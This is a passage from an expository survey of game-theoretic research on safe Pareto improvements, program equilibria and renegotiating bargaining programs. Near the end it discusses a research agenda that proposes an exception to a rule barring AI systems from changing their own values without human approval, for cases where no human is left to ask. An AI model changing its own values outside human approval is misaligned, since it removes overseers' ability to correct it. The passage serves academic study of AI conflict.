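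They also show that representatives could satisfy both assumptions at once. Suppose each representative owns a book that lists one game of every possible structure, with a recommended action for each. The representatives delete strictly dominated actions from the game in front of them, look up the matching page and play the recommended action. The recommendations can be anything, so the assumptions put very few limits on how the representatives play any single game.

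A similar assumption about weakly dominated actions, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, would lead to contradictions. In some games, removing such actions leaves a different single outcome depending on the order of removal, so the representatives would have to reach two different outcomes at once.

### When only one player can commit

In another example, two players each send a robot to work on one of two projects. Player 1 prefers project 1 and player 2 prefers project 2, but the robots work better together. They share a resource that robot 2 manages. Robot 1 can steal from it (T) or refrain (R), and robot 2 can control access tightly (C) or allow free access (F). The number in each action is the project, and player 1's payoff comes first. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, give these payoffs:

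| | C1 | C2 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 4, 2 | 1, 1 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| T2 | 1, 1 | 2, 4 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| R1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 5, 3 | 3, 2 |
| R2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 3, 5 |

Stealing is better for player 1 whatever robot 2 does, and if robot 2 expects theft, tight control is better for player 2. So by default the robots end up in the top left quarter, where they still have to settle on a project.

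Player 1 can improve on this by acting alone. She forbids her robot to steal and tells it to value R1 and R2 as it would have valued T1 and T2 under tight control. Free access is then better for robot 2. Player 2's payoffs are exactly 1 higher than in the matching default outcomes, so the new game has the same structure. By the second assumption, the robots would choose the same projects as before, and both players would gain at least 1 in every case.

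If player 1 banned theft but left her robot's other aims alone, her robot would do at least as well with R1 as with R2, whatever robot 2 did. The robots would probably work on project 1, and player 2 would get 3, although the default might have given him 4.

Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that an SPI can be useful to player 1 even though she could simply commit to R1. Player 2's best reply to R1 would be F1, which would give her 5, the most she can get honestly. But a player who can commit often cannot count on others to give their best reply. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. A proposer who relied on best replies would offer almost nothing, but in experiments people often end up with an equal split. Someone who wants a reputation for resisting coercion may also retaliate against a commitment that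 leaves him worse off. He has no such reason to resist an SPI, and a reputation for accepting SPIs would benefit him.

### The cost of finding an SPI

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has an SPI that follows from their two assumptions is NP-complete, even with two players and if only one of them commits. A proposed solution is therefore easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

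After deleting dominated actions, which is easy, we must match the remaining actions with actions of the original game so that the structure stays the same and no result gets worse. This matching is the difficult step, and it is at least as hard as finding a copy of one network inside another. If the original game has m actions in total and l survive the deletion, a search takes time on the order of mˡ, so it is feasible when few actions survive.

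Finding a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is much easier if the representatives can choose between meaningless tokens, which the players translate into real results or lotteries over them. The players can then replace any bad result with a better one and leave the rest unchanged. If we know which results are possible, deciding whether an SPI exists takes polynomial time.

Even then, requiring safety can rule out improvements that both players would accept in expectation. Suppose the representatives are equally likely to reach a result worth 4 to the first player and 0 to the second, or the reverse, so each player expects 2. The players could instead impose a result worth 3 to each, but whoever would have got 4 would lose 1. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) can't change either of the original results, because no available lottery makes one player better off without hurting the other. Players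 willing to act on probabilistic beliefs have more options.

### Promises that others can check afterwards

To make the SPI in the Demand Game credible, a parliament must show that its commission really cares about the artificial penalty. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that this takes much insight into how the representatives decide, and seems impossible if the people with a stake in the result make the decisions in their own heads. They study promises that an observer can check by watching what the players do. Courts or the fear of losing a good reputation can enforce such promises.

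The simplest commitment is **disarmament**, a promise to give up certain actions. In a version of the robots' game with only one project, robot 1 steals and robot 2 controls access, so player 1 gets a payoff of 1 and player 2 gets 2. If player 1 promises not to steal, robot 2 allows free access and both players get 4.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that, under the two assumptions, every SPI is one of two kinds once we delete the dominated actions from both games. Either every result of the new game is at least as good for everyone as every result of the old one, or the games have the same structure and the matching between them makes nobody worse off.

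The Demand Game therefore has no SPI by disarmament. No result gives both countries 2, which rules out the first kind. For the second, the result worth (2, 0) must match one at least as good for both countries, and the only such results are also worth (2, 0). The same is true of (0, 2), so each country's payoffs of 2 and 0 stay the same. A matching can only multiply a player's payoffs by one constant and add another, so if two different payoffs stay the same, all of them do, including the −3 for war.

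Deciding whether a game has any disarmament SPI is NP-complete, even with two players and only one of them disarming. Checking whether a particular disarmament is an SPI is as hard as deciding whether two networks are identical apart from their labels. Computer scientists know of no polynomial-time method for this but believe it is easier than NP-complete problems.

**Token games.** The players can also agree to settle a dispute by playing a substitute game. They write down their choices, reveal them at the same time, and carry out the real result, or lottery over results, that the agreement assigns to that pair of choices. Unlike Oesterheld and Conitzer's representatives, the players value each pair of choices by what they will actually get from it.

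Sauerberg and Oesterheld give the example of two countries that dispute a newly ice-free seaway. Each can claim the whole seaway or only the disputed part, and can send its navy or make an announcement. Announcing a partial claim is better than either way of claiming the whole, whatever the other country does, so by default both make partial claims. The first two columns of payoffs below compare that default with a token game:

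| Choices | Default payoffs | Token payoffs | How the countries carry out the token result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | 20%: both announce partial claims; 40% each: one of them takes the whole seaway |
| First sends navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | 2/3: the first takes the whole seaway; 1/3: the second does |
| Second sends navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 | The same with the countries swapped |
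| Both send navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | 50%: both announce partial claims; 50%: both send navies |

If both countries have agreed to this, taking the whole seaway is worth 8 to the country that gets it and −1 to the other. Every token payoff is 2 plus 0.6 times the default payoff, so the two games have the same structure. (The paper prints −5.5 in the last row, but its formula gives −4.) Neither country does worse in any row, so the token game is an SPI.

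The countries could not have agreed on one fixed lottery instead. If each country is confident of getting close to 5 by default, it will reject any lottery that gives it much less, and no outcome gives the countries more than 7 in total.

Half the time, two token navies still lead to a real battle. If the countries replaced that battle with a harmless outcome, such as 2.5 each, naming the navy would become the better choice whatever the other country did. Both would name it, and a country that would otherwise have got 5 would get 2.5. In the Demand Game, the commissions' pay took the place of a real threat, but the players here have no representatives whose pay they could adjust.

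For two players, Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe exactly when such a same-structure token game is possible. Here, a default payoff pair is "stuck" if no lottery over the game's outcomes can raise one player's payoff without lowering the other's.

- If no pair is stuck, there is an SPI.
- If two or more pairs are stuck, there is none, by the argument just given for disarmament.
- If exactly one pair is stuck, there is an SPI if it gives each player that player's highest or lowest default payoff, and none if it gives neither player an extreme payoff. If only one player's payoff is extreme, there is an SPI exactly when lotteries can raise that player's payoff in every other default result that gives it a different payoff, without changing the other player's.

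In the Demand Game, no outcome has a total payoff above 2, so neither country can improve on (2, 0), (0, 2) or (1, 1) without making the other worse off. The first kind of SPI would need a lottery worth at least 2 to each country, which is impossible for the same reason, so token games can't help Aliceland and Bobbesia.

Deciding whether a token SPI exists takes polynomial time if the agreement can use lotteries. If each pair of choices must lead to a definite result, it still takes polynomial time for any fixed number of players.

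**Commitments conditional on the default.** If the two countries could prove what each would have done in the original Demand Game, they could agree to do the same unless both would have demanded the desert, in which case both will refrain. This replaces the war with a result worth 1 to each and leaves every other outcome unchanged.

If all the players can make such a promise, an SPI exists exactly when some outcome they might reach by default can be Pareto-improved. Deciding whether one exists takes polynomial time. The proof does not use the second assumption, because the players act on the default itself rather than on their play in a similar game.

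However, the players must be able to prove what their default is. If a country could merely state it, it would always claim that it would have demanded the desert, because that would get it 2 instead of 1 against a country that refrains, and 1 instead of 0 against one that demands. Both would make this claim and get 1, so a country that would have got 2 by default would lose. Sauerberg and Oesterheld accept that the condition is hard to meet. They suggest that a player might meet it if, for example, they are known to copy a public figure's strategy or to follow the advice of a forthcoming paper.

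Sometimes only one player can reveal its default. In the game with two projects, player 1 could promise not to steal and to work on whichever project she would have chosen as a thief. Finding such SPIs is NP-hard. It may be even harder than solving NP-complete problems, because it requires checking that every matching between the two games makes nobody worse off.

| Commitment | Can it improve the Demand Game? | Deciding whether a game has such an SPI |
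|---|---|---|
| New actions and aims for representatives | yes | NP-complete |
| Disarmament | no | NP-complete |
| Token game with lotteries | no | polynomial |
| Token game without lotteries | no | polynomial for a fixed number of players |
| Conditional on everyone's default | yes | polynomial |
| Conditional on one player's default | no | NP-hard |

### Inference from constraints

One could also make other assumptions about how people play related games. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) study what follows from an arbitrary list of outcome correspondences. In their setting, someone has to choose which of several games a group will play, and wants to know whether one game is certain to turn out at least as well as another. The outcomes may be judged by the preferences of the players, of one player or of the person choosing.

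Checking whether a commitment makes any player worse off can be treated as a constraint problem, like a sudoku. Each game is a cell, its possible results are the cell's possible entries, and each assumed correspondence between two games' results is a constraint on their cells. A complete solution is one way the group might play all the games without violating any assumption. Game Y is a safe improvement on game X if, in every solution, Y's result is at least as good as X's for every player.

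One way to test whether Y is a safe improvement on X is to add to the puzzle the constraint that Y's result is not at least as good as X's. If the puzzle still has a solution, that solution is a counterexample. If it has none, Y is a safe improvement. Deciding this is co-NP-complete, so a counterexample can be checked quickly once found, but no known method settles every case quickly. The problem remains co-NP-complete even if the games are small and the list of assumptions includes the usual two.

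A faster method is to apply simple rules repeatedly, such as chaining two correspondences or combining two that link the same pair of games. This takes polynomial time but can miss valid conclusions. Suppose four games, A, B, C and D, each have the possible results 1, 2 and 3. We know that every two of these games have different results, except possibly A and D. B and C have different results, and A and D each differ from both, so A and D must share the third result. If every result is worth more in D than in A, then D is a safe improvement on A. The rules can't derive this, because we can't infer how A compares with D from the fact that both differ from B, or from the fact that both differ from C.

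Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the rules find every valid conclusion if the constraints are "max-closed". Constraints are max-closed if we can rank the results within each game so that, whenever a constraint allows (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), it also allows the pair made of the higher-ranked x and the higher-ranked y. The ranking need not reflect anyone's preferences. No ranking works for the constraints in the example with four games. With the ranking 1, 2, 3, for instance, they allow (1, 2) and (2, 1) but not (2, 2).

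The two standard assumptions are max-closed, and so is the assumption that players reach a Nash equilibrium in fixed actions when one exists. Another max-closed assumption concerns games in which two players each choose a bold or a cautious action. Suppose both get 8 if both are bold and 7 if both are cautious, while a player who is bold alone gets 0 and the other gets 4. If we change the payoffs to make being bold more attractive to both, a player who would have been bold before will plausibly still be bold, while one who would have been cautious might now do either. This does not make the new game a safe improvement, because if both players would have been cautious before, one might now be bold while the other stays cautious.

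With max-closed constraints and a finite list of games, safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) can be found in polynomial time. This is compatible with the earlier NP-completeness result, which applies when players can give their representatives any utility function and so have infinitely many games to choose from. For infinite collections of games with finitely many outcomes each, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any valid conclusion follows from finitely many of the games and constraints. The earlier finding about SPIs that are provable by the rules therefore covers every SPI that follows from the two assumptions, whatever reasoning is used to derive it.

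### If the representatives play the two games differently

Only one of the two games ever takes place, so nobody can check the second assumption by comparing their results. The assumption may be false for several reasons.

Schelling observed that people often coordinate on a solution that stands out because of its name or history, neither of which appears in the payoffs. If Aliceland has the more famous army, both commissions may expect Bobbesia to back down in the original game. Once the parliaments have ruled out armies, the commissions may think of Bobbesia's more persuasive leader and expect Aliceland to back down. Aliceland then gets 0 instead of 2.

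Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest counting any context that matters as part of the game, so the assumption would not apply to two games with different contexts. This protects the theorem, but the parliaments must still judge whether armies matter to their commissions in ways the payoffs leave out.

Even if the assumption is false, the change can't make both countries worse off, because their real payoffs always add up to 2 in the new game and never add up to more than 2 in the original game with both countries armed. One country can still lose up to 2.

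Aliceland may still gain on average. Let w be the probability of war in the original game, and let e be the probability that Aliceland would have won the desert in that game but loses it to Bobbesia in the new one. If nothing else goes wrong, the change is worth 4w − 2e to Aliceland, so it should agree if e is less than 2w. But this calculation depends on the kind of probabilities that SPIs were supposed to make unnecessary.

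Randomisation also breaks the assumption. Suppose each commission would demand the desert with probability 1/4 in either game, randomising independently each time. Aliceland might then win the desert in the original game but lose it in the new one. Its expected payoff rises from 0.75 to 1, but about 26% of the time it does worse than it would have in the original game. No country is worse off on average, though, as long as matching results are equally likely in the two games, whatever those probabilities are. Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid the issue by supposing that any randomising took place when the representatives' books were printed.

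The commissioners may also care about more than their pay. They know that two unarmed demands will cost them money but kill no one. If they are patriotic enough, they will both demand the desert, and a country that would have got 2 gets 1. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives have no aims of their own.

The first assumption can fail if the representatives can also bind themselves or if they play repeatedly. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player may have good reason to cooperate even though defecting is dominant in a single round.

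Finally, the guarantee assumes that the choice of representatives is fixed. If the parliaments know in advance that they will adopt the SPI, each risks less by appointing a commission that always makes demands. When both appoint such commissions, each country loses 3 in the original game but gains 1 in the new one. Both parliaments may therefore appoint them, and a country that would have got 2 with the commissions chosen otherwise then gets only 1. With the same demanding commissions in place, the SPI is still no worse for either country than the original game.

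### Choosing among several SPIs

A game may have more than one SPI, and the players may disagree about which to adopt. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine an extra unarmed way of demanding the desert. If both countries use it, Aliceland annexes the desert peacefully. One SPI replaces war with a result worth 1 to each country, and the other replaces it with Aliceland's annexation. Aliceland prefers the annexation and Bobbesia prefers the other result, so the countries have a new bargaining problem.

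Sometimes a player can't tell which SPI it prefers. If one mostly improves the result of a war and another mostly improves the other results, the choice depends on how likely a war is. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) show that, for token games with lotteries and for commitments conditional on everyone's default, finding the SPI with the highest total expected utility takes polynomial time. (There may be no highest total, only a limit that the players can approach as closely as they like.) But the players must first supply the probabilities and agree to maximise the total.

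Oesterheld and Conitzer admit that the problem is real, but argue that a player can benefit from SPIs without solving it. The player can accept whatever SPI the others propose, as long as no further SPI would improve on it. In the Demand Game, Bobbesia would then get 0 instead of −3 whenever there would have been a war, even if Aliceland insisted on its favourite SPI. If every player is willing to accept any such proposal, they still need a way to choose an SPI. In a symmetric game, a symmetric SPI is a natural choice.

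If both countries insist on different SPIs, the result depends on their instructions for disagreement. A country can deter cheating by telling its commission to demand the desert with an army unless the other side's instructions are identical, but if both countries do this and name different SPIs, war is certain. If each country instead tells its commission to play the original game when the proposals differ, both end up with the default.

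## Conditional commitments between programs that read each other

The contracts that bound Aliceland and Bobbesia to disarm had to refer to each other, because neither country would disarm unless the other did. Such promises can become circular. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements, since each price would have to be $50 below the other.

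The circularity disappears if each commitment depends on the wording of the other commitment rather than on the action it leads to. Computer programs are a convenient way to write such commitments. In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the text of the other players' programs and then chooses an action in the original game. The programs must always finish running, which rules out pairs that each wait for the other's action.

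### Cooperation in a single round

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, uses this idea to obtain cooperation in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so unbound players both defect and get 1 each.

Now suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both cooperate and get 2. If one player submits anything else, the opponent's program defects, and the player who changed gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so the two programs are a Nash equilibrium of the program game, which Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium.

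The same trick works for any finite game. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it plays its best response. Each player submits the same program, which carries out an agreed set of strategies if all the texts match. If a player's text differs, the other programs hold that player to its minimax payoff. No player gains by submitting something else, as long as the agreed strategies give every player at least its minimax payoff.

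Tennenholtz lets players randomise only independently of each other, which limits what they can achieve in some games. For example:

| | Fight | Give way |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| Give way | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

If the players randomise independently, the most they can both expect is 3.125, which they get by each fighting with probability 5/8. If they could toss a shared coin to decide who gives way, each would expect 5.

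Kalai and colleagues show how commitments can replace the shared coin. Each player names a lottery over outcomes and picks a number between 0 and 1 and a fallback action. If both name the same lottery, the fractional part of the sum of their numbers decides the outcome. As long as one player picks its number at random, every fractional part is equally likely, so the other player can't influence the draw. If they name different lotteries, each plays its fallback action, which holds the other to its minimax payoff. In this game, both would fight and get 2.

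The commitment folk theorem states that every finite two-player game has a single set of commitment devices with a Nash equilibrium for each pair of payoffs that a joint lottery over actions could give the players, as long as each player gets at least its minimax payoff. The name comes from the folk theorem for repeated games, which yields the same set of payoffs. The devices are voluntary, so a player can always choose an action without using one, and the opponent's device cannot respond to which action that player chose.

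### Possible outcomes and safe commitments

These theorems establish which results conditional commitments can sustain, and those include bad results, so the theorems don't show that a given player does no worse by binding itself. The two firms that set their output simultaneously each produced 4 and earned 16. If both instead submit a program that produces 5 when the texts match and 12 when they don't, each produces 5, the price is 2, and each earns 10. If one firm submitted any other program, its rival would produce 12, which would drive the price to zero and leave the first firm with nothing. The pair of matching programs is therefore a program equilibrium, although both firms would have earned more unbound.

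Players also have to settle on the same equilibrium, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge takes a high degree of coordination because there are so many to choose from. If two players both want to cooperate but one names a variable differently, their programs' texts don't match and both defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call the equilibria in Tennenholtz's proof very brittle. They study programs that run the opponent's program and therefore respond the same way to any two opponents that act alike. Other researchers have designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the opponent will. This approach relies on Löb's theorem, a result in logic.

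In the prisoner's dilemma, we can get closer to a guarantee for a single player by comparing two programs, "cooperate only with an exact copy" and "always defect". Against a copy of the first program, the first gets 2 and the second gets 1. Against any other program, both defect, so they do equally well unless the opponent treats them differently. A strange opponent could, for example, cooperate with "always defect" and defect against everything else. A player who is sure of not meeting such an opponent does at least as well by making the conditional commitment.

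### How a program renegotiates

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) proves a guarantee of this kind for bargaining. Each player chooses the program with the highest expected payoff given its own beliefs about what the other will submit. Those beliefs may be wrong, and the proof does not assume that the players reach a Nash equilibrium.

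Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, must divide a gas field worth 100. If their demands add up to more than 100, they go to court and each loses 40. Alder thinks Birch has probably, with a chance of 90%, submitted a program that gives in to an unconditional demand for 70 but demands 70 from any other program. Otherwise, Birch's program always demands 70. Alder's best program is then "always demand 70", which is worth

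0.9 · 70 − 0.1 · 40 = 59

Any other program would get at most 30. But if Birch has the same beliefs about Alder, both companies always demand 70, and both lose 40. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe a similar failure between two AI assistants trying to schedule a meeting.

Alder can turn "always demand 70" into a renegotiating program, with the original program as its default. The new program works as follows:

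1. It checks whether Birch's program also renegotiates. If not, it runs its default against Birch's program.
2. If Birch's program does renegotiate, it works out what would happen if the two defaults played each other.
3. It lists outcomes that Alder would accept in place of that result, all of them at least as good for both companies. It also works out Birch's list.
4. If the lists overlap, it plays its part in one of the shared outcomes, chosen by a rule that both programs use. If they don't overlap, it does what its default would have done against Birch's default.

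In a simpler version, each program proposes a single improvement and accepts it only if the other proposes the same one. Two companies that want to avoid court but propose different settlements would still go to court. This is again the problem of choosing among several SPIs. A match is more likely if each program proposes a list of improvements.

The companies must also share a rule for choosing from the overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that neither company has a reason to hold out for a different rule, because a company that disliked the shared one could shorten its list to compensate.

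Suppose Alder lists the option of giving the field to charity, which leaves both companies with 0. Let q be the probability that a Birch whose default always demands 70 would also accept this. Alder's expected payoff rises from 59 to 59 + 4q. Alder's demand is unchanged, so if Birch's program responds to that demand as before, Alder loses nothing by renegotiating.

### Why renegotiating is no worse

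The proof depends on what DiGiovanni and colleagues call certainty that renegotiation won't be punished. Alder must be sure that, whenever the two programs fail to renegotiate, Birch's program responds to Alder's new program exactly as it would have responded to Alder's default. Alder's default must also respond to a renegotiating program from Birch as it would to Birch's default.

There are three cases:

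- If Birch's program doesn't renegotiate, Alder's runs its default, and Birch's responds as it would have to that default. Alder's payoff is the same as before.
- If both programs renegotiate but agree on nothing, they do what their defaults would have done. Alder's payoff is again the same.
- If they agree, the result is at least as good for Alder as the default result.

Renegotiating is therefore no worse for Alder against any program that Alder thinks Birch might have submitted. This is statewise dominance, with Birch's possible programs as the states. But renegotiating could still leave Alder worse off if Alder is wrong to rule out the programs that would punish renegotiation.

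This argument also fills a gap in the case for SPIs. An instruction to representatives may be better for everyone than some default instruction, yet a player may prefer a third instruction to both, a point DiGiovanni credits to Caspar Oesterheld. With renegotiation, the default can be any program, so a player can start from whichever one it thinks best and add renegotiation to it.

The proof only compares one commitment with another. To conclude that renegotiating is no worse than staying unbound, we also need the default to do what the unbound player would have done, and opponents to respond to it as they would have responded to that player.

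### The payoff that renegotiation guarantees

An outcome is efficient if no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. For the gas field, the efficient outcomes are the divisions that waste nothing. Alder's worst efficient outcome gives Birch the whole field and leaves Alder with 0, and the reverse holds for Birch. The players' worst efficient payoffs, here 0 and 0, are together called the Pareto meet minimum.

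DiGiovanni and colleagues show how players can guarantee themselves at least this much without agreeing on a settlement beforehand. If the companies would otherwise go to court, Alder adds to its list every outcome in which Birch gets exactly 0 and Alder gets 0 or more, and Birch does the same with the roles reversed. Both lists then include the outcome in which both companies get 0, whatever else is on them.

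Before Alder's program adds any outcome to its list, it should work out what would have happened without the addition. Suppose some version of Birch's program would have agreed to a lottery worth 60 to Alder and −10 to Birch. If Alder's list always included 0 for both, the shared rule might pick that outcome, leaving Alder 60 worse off. Against this version of Birch's program, Alder's should add only outcomes that raise Birch to 0 and leave Alder with at least 60.

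Alder also has a reason not to offer Birch more. Suppose Birch would have accepted a settlement that gave Alder 90 and Birch 10. If Alder's list also included an equal split, Birch could get 50 by striking the 90-10 settlement off its own list. Birch has no such incentive if Alder offers it no more than the higher of 0 and what it would have got anyway.

The theorem makes these assumptions about the beliefs of the players and the shared rule:

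- Renegotiation itself won't be punished, as before.
- If a player adds outcomes of the kind just described, the other player's list will stay the same or gain some of the same outcomes.
- If the only new outcomes in the overlap are at least as good for both players as the one the rule would have picked, its new pick is also at least as good for both.

Adding the outcomes then can't hurt Alder. If Birch's list contains none of them, the overlap doesn't change. If it contains some, these are at least as good for both companies as the old result, so by the last assumption the new result is too. The same reasoning applies to Birch. If each company adds outcomes whenever doing so doesn't lower its expected payoff, neither gets less than 0.

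*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, lists further conditions. The players must know each other's payoffs, know that the programs are binding, and submit their programs independently. Each player must also either regard its own choice as almost no evidence about the others' choices or disregard such evidence, as an agent that follows CDT would.

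The guarantee is modest for ordinary disputes, since Alder could have secured 0 by giving Birch the whole field. It matters more when a failed negotiation would be catastrophic. Macé and colleagues give the example of mutually assured destruction, where renegotiation prevents annihilation if both sides would rather yield to any demand than be destroyed.

### Why it guarantees no more

Suppose each company is sure that the other will accept any outcome that gives both of them at least 0. Alder then lists only outcomes in which Birch gets 0, because it expects to receive the full 100. Birch likewise lists only outcomes in which Alder gets 0. The lists overlap only where both get 0, so the companies avoid court but waste the field. Their beliefs satisfy the conditions of the theorem, since neither expects the other to change its list in response.

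DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that repeated renegotiation need not help the companies much, however many rounds the programs run, even if every round makes both companies strictly better off. Suppose Alder thinks that Birch will almost certainly let it have up to 99 by the last round, and that this requires Alder to concede 1. Alder can spread that concession over all the rounds in tiny steps. If Birch reasons the same way, each company gains a little in every round and ends up with 1.

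We could replace 1 with any smaller amount. The proof covers games with a continuous range of payoffs in which the players' interests are not completely opposed and no outcome gives two players their highest possible payoffs. In such games, these conditions alone guarantee nothing above the Pareto meet minimum. Players with more accurate beliefs could still divide the field without waste.

### Would the other side demand more?

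The most doubtful assumption is that opponents won't take a harder line against a player that is willing to renegotiate. Alder expected Birch's program to give in to an unconditional demand for 70, but his new program's demand, "Demand 70, but settle for charity if we would otherwise go to court", may not count as unconditional. If Birch's program doesn't renegotiate and gives in only to the exact text "always demand 70", Alder's new program will lose 40 where the old one would have won 70.

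Let e be the probability that a Birch that would have given in reacts in this way. Renegotiating then changes Alder's expected payoff by

4q − 0.9 · 110e = 4q − 99e

Even if q is 1, this is negative once e exceeds about 4%. Alder already expects to get its way nine times in ten, so the fallback saves it little, and even a small risk of punishment outweighs the benefit.

DiGiovanni examines this assumption in his research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems. The agenda's main argument for the assumption is that Alder can make the fallback conditional on Birch not bargaining harder against players that renegotiate. If Birch did, it would lose the fallback, and with it the reason for bargaining harder.

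The published program offers the fallback without this condition to any program that renegotiates by lists, so Birch has little to lose by taking a harder line. DiGiovanni credits Lukas Finnveden with the objection and accepts that the program should be reworked. Making the offer conditional seems a straightforward repair, but he says this still needs to be confirmed formally. The theorem remains true given its assumptions, but the published program used to prove it gives opponents a reason to violate them.

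The repair may not deter opponents that stay out of renegotiation, because they have no fallback to lose. Such an opponent might follow a crude rule, such as demanding more from anyone who uses SPIs at all, rather than study Alder's program in detail. DiGiovanni notes that agents may have reason to rely on crude rules if they fear that others could exploit a more detailed reading.

A player risks less by choosing an aggressive default once it expects a fallback, just as the parliaments risked less by appointing demanding commissions once they expected an SPI. Suppose Birch thinks Alder will give in to an unconditional demand with probability y, and Birch could get 30 by backing down. Without a fallback, demanding 70 has an expected value of 70y − 40(1 − y), which is better than backing down only if y is above 7/11 (about 64%). If Birch can count on a fallback of 0, the expected value is 70y,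 which is better than 30 if y is above 3/7 (about 43%). If Birch puts y at 50%, it would therefore demand 70 only because it expects the fallback.

DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. A player may refuse to take part in an SPI unless the other side's demands meet some condition that rules this out. The agenda considers two:

- participation independence: the demands are the same as they would be if the counterpart did not take part
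- foreknowledge independence: the demands are the same as they would be if the agent had known beforehand that the counterpart would not take part

In the example, Birch can satisfy participation independence, because its program demands 70 whether or not Alder's program renegotiates. But Birch violates foreknowledge independence, because it would have settled for 30 had it known that Alder's program would not renegotiate. If Alder's program does not renegotiate and also demands 70, they go to court over a demand that Birch made only because it was counting on renegotiation. When players submit their programs independently, renegotiating programs automatically satisfy participation independence. The agenda leaves open whether counterparts should also insist on foreknowledge independence.

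Outside a program game, Alder might be unable to check how Birch would have treated a player that didn't renegotiate. DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals may avoid this difficulty. An agent gives its successor a new goal so that others threaten that goal instead of the original one. The successor concedes as much as before, but if someone carries out the threat, the original goal is unharmed. A counterpart might then need to verify only the change of goal.

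It may matter whether an agent adopts the surrogate goal before or after it fixes its demands. An agent that already has the goal has something to lose from threats to it, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. It has no such reason if it fixes its demands first. The agenda also includes the question of what happens when one agent can announce its commitment first. Unpublished work at the Center suggests that the main argument for renegotiation does not require simultaneous commitments, but DiGiovanni says this needs a more careful check.

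Developers could rule out SPIs by accident. DiGiovanni's example is a rule that forbids an AI system from changing its values without human approval. If no human were left to ask, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal even when that would help it avoid a destructive conflict. The agenda proposes an exception for this case. It also includes plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out SPIs later. In the Center's experience so far, models reason poorly about SPIs, even with a lot of background material, although they help with some conceptual tasks.

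## Commitments made before every possibility is known

Alder's proof that renegotiating is no worse covered only the programs that Alder thought Birch might have submitted. Every ex ante proof has this limit, because it adds up results over the possibilities in the agent's prior and so does not cover events the agent never thought of.

### Unlikely and unconceived possibilities

Suppose a baker can bind herself to buy all her flour from one mill for a year, which would save her 10. If the flour turned out to be contaminated, the contract would cost her 200, while a baker without a contract would switch mills and lose nothing. If p is the probability of contamination, signing is worth

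10(1 − p) − 200p = 10 − 210p

which is positive when p is below 1/21, or about 4.8%.

A baker who puts the risk at 1% can sign and expect 7.9. She can also ask for a clause that ends the contract if the flour is contaminated, which would raise the expected value to 9.9. If she puts the risk at 10%, she should not sign without the clause.

Another baker has never thought of contamination, so she values the contract at 10 whatever the risk and doesn't ask for the clause. The basic inequality does not apply to her, because it requires her to be able to commit to whatever she would have done unbound. Unbound, she would have switched mills on hearing the news, but she cannot write that into a contract today.

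She also differs from a baker who gives contamination a probability of zero. Schipper, an economist, shows how to tell them apart by their choices. An event is null for an agent if what would happen in it makes no difference to her choices. For someone who is certain that the flour is clean, contamination is null but clean flour is not. Schipper finds that a person is unaware of an event exactly when both the event and its negation are null for her. Someone unaware of contamination may also change her mind on hearing that the flour might or might not be contaminated, although that statement is true whatever happens.

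Bayes' rule does not help her, because if she is certain that one of two things will happen, conditioning can never raise the probability of a third above zero. She could reserve some probability for "something I haven't thought of". This might make her more cautious, but she would have to guess how bad the unknown thing was, and she still couldn't write a clause for it.

Chávez and Shachter (1995), in *Decision Flexibility*, illustrate the problem using a plan to ferry missionaries across a river past cannibals. The planner allows for a broken oar and a thunderstorm, but not for the leak that the boat then springs. They think it is infeasible to plan for everything left out. They suggest testing how well a plan performs when the stated probabilities change, as a clue to how well it would perform if something left out happened.

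Their test measures how far an act falls short of the best one, averaged over every probability of a stated event from 0 to 1. Suppose the baker's contract gains 10 if flour prices rise and loses 14 if they fall. At her own estimate of an 80% chance of a rise, signing is worth 5.2. Averaged over all the probabilities, it is worth −2, so the test counts not signing as more flexible. But because expected value is linear in the probability, this average is the same as the value at 50%. The test therefore replaces the baker's prior with a less confident one, and neither prior includes the possibility of contamination.

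### Kreps on keeping options open

People often pay to keep an option without being able to say what they would use it for. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studies choices between menus, which are sets from which the agent will later pick one item. Binding oneself to a fixed act means choosing a menu with a single item. With finitely many possible items, his axioms are:

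1. The agent can rank all menus consistently.
2. A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains.
3. If adding B to A does not improve A, then adding B does not improve any larger menu that contains A.

The third axiom makes sense because the agent will pick only one item. If a carpenter with a saw available would never pick the lathe, then also having a drill gives her no reason to pick the lathe.

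Kreps's theorem is that these axioms hold if and only if the agent ranks menus as if by the formula

V(A) = Σₛ max uₛ(x) over all x in A

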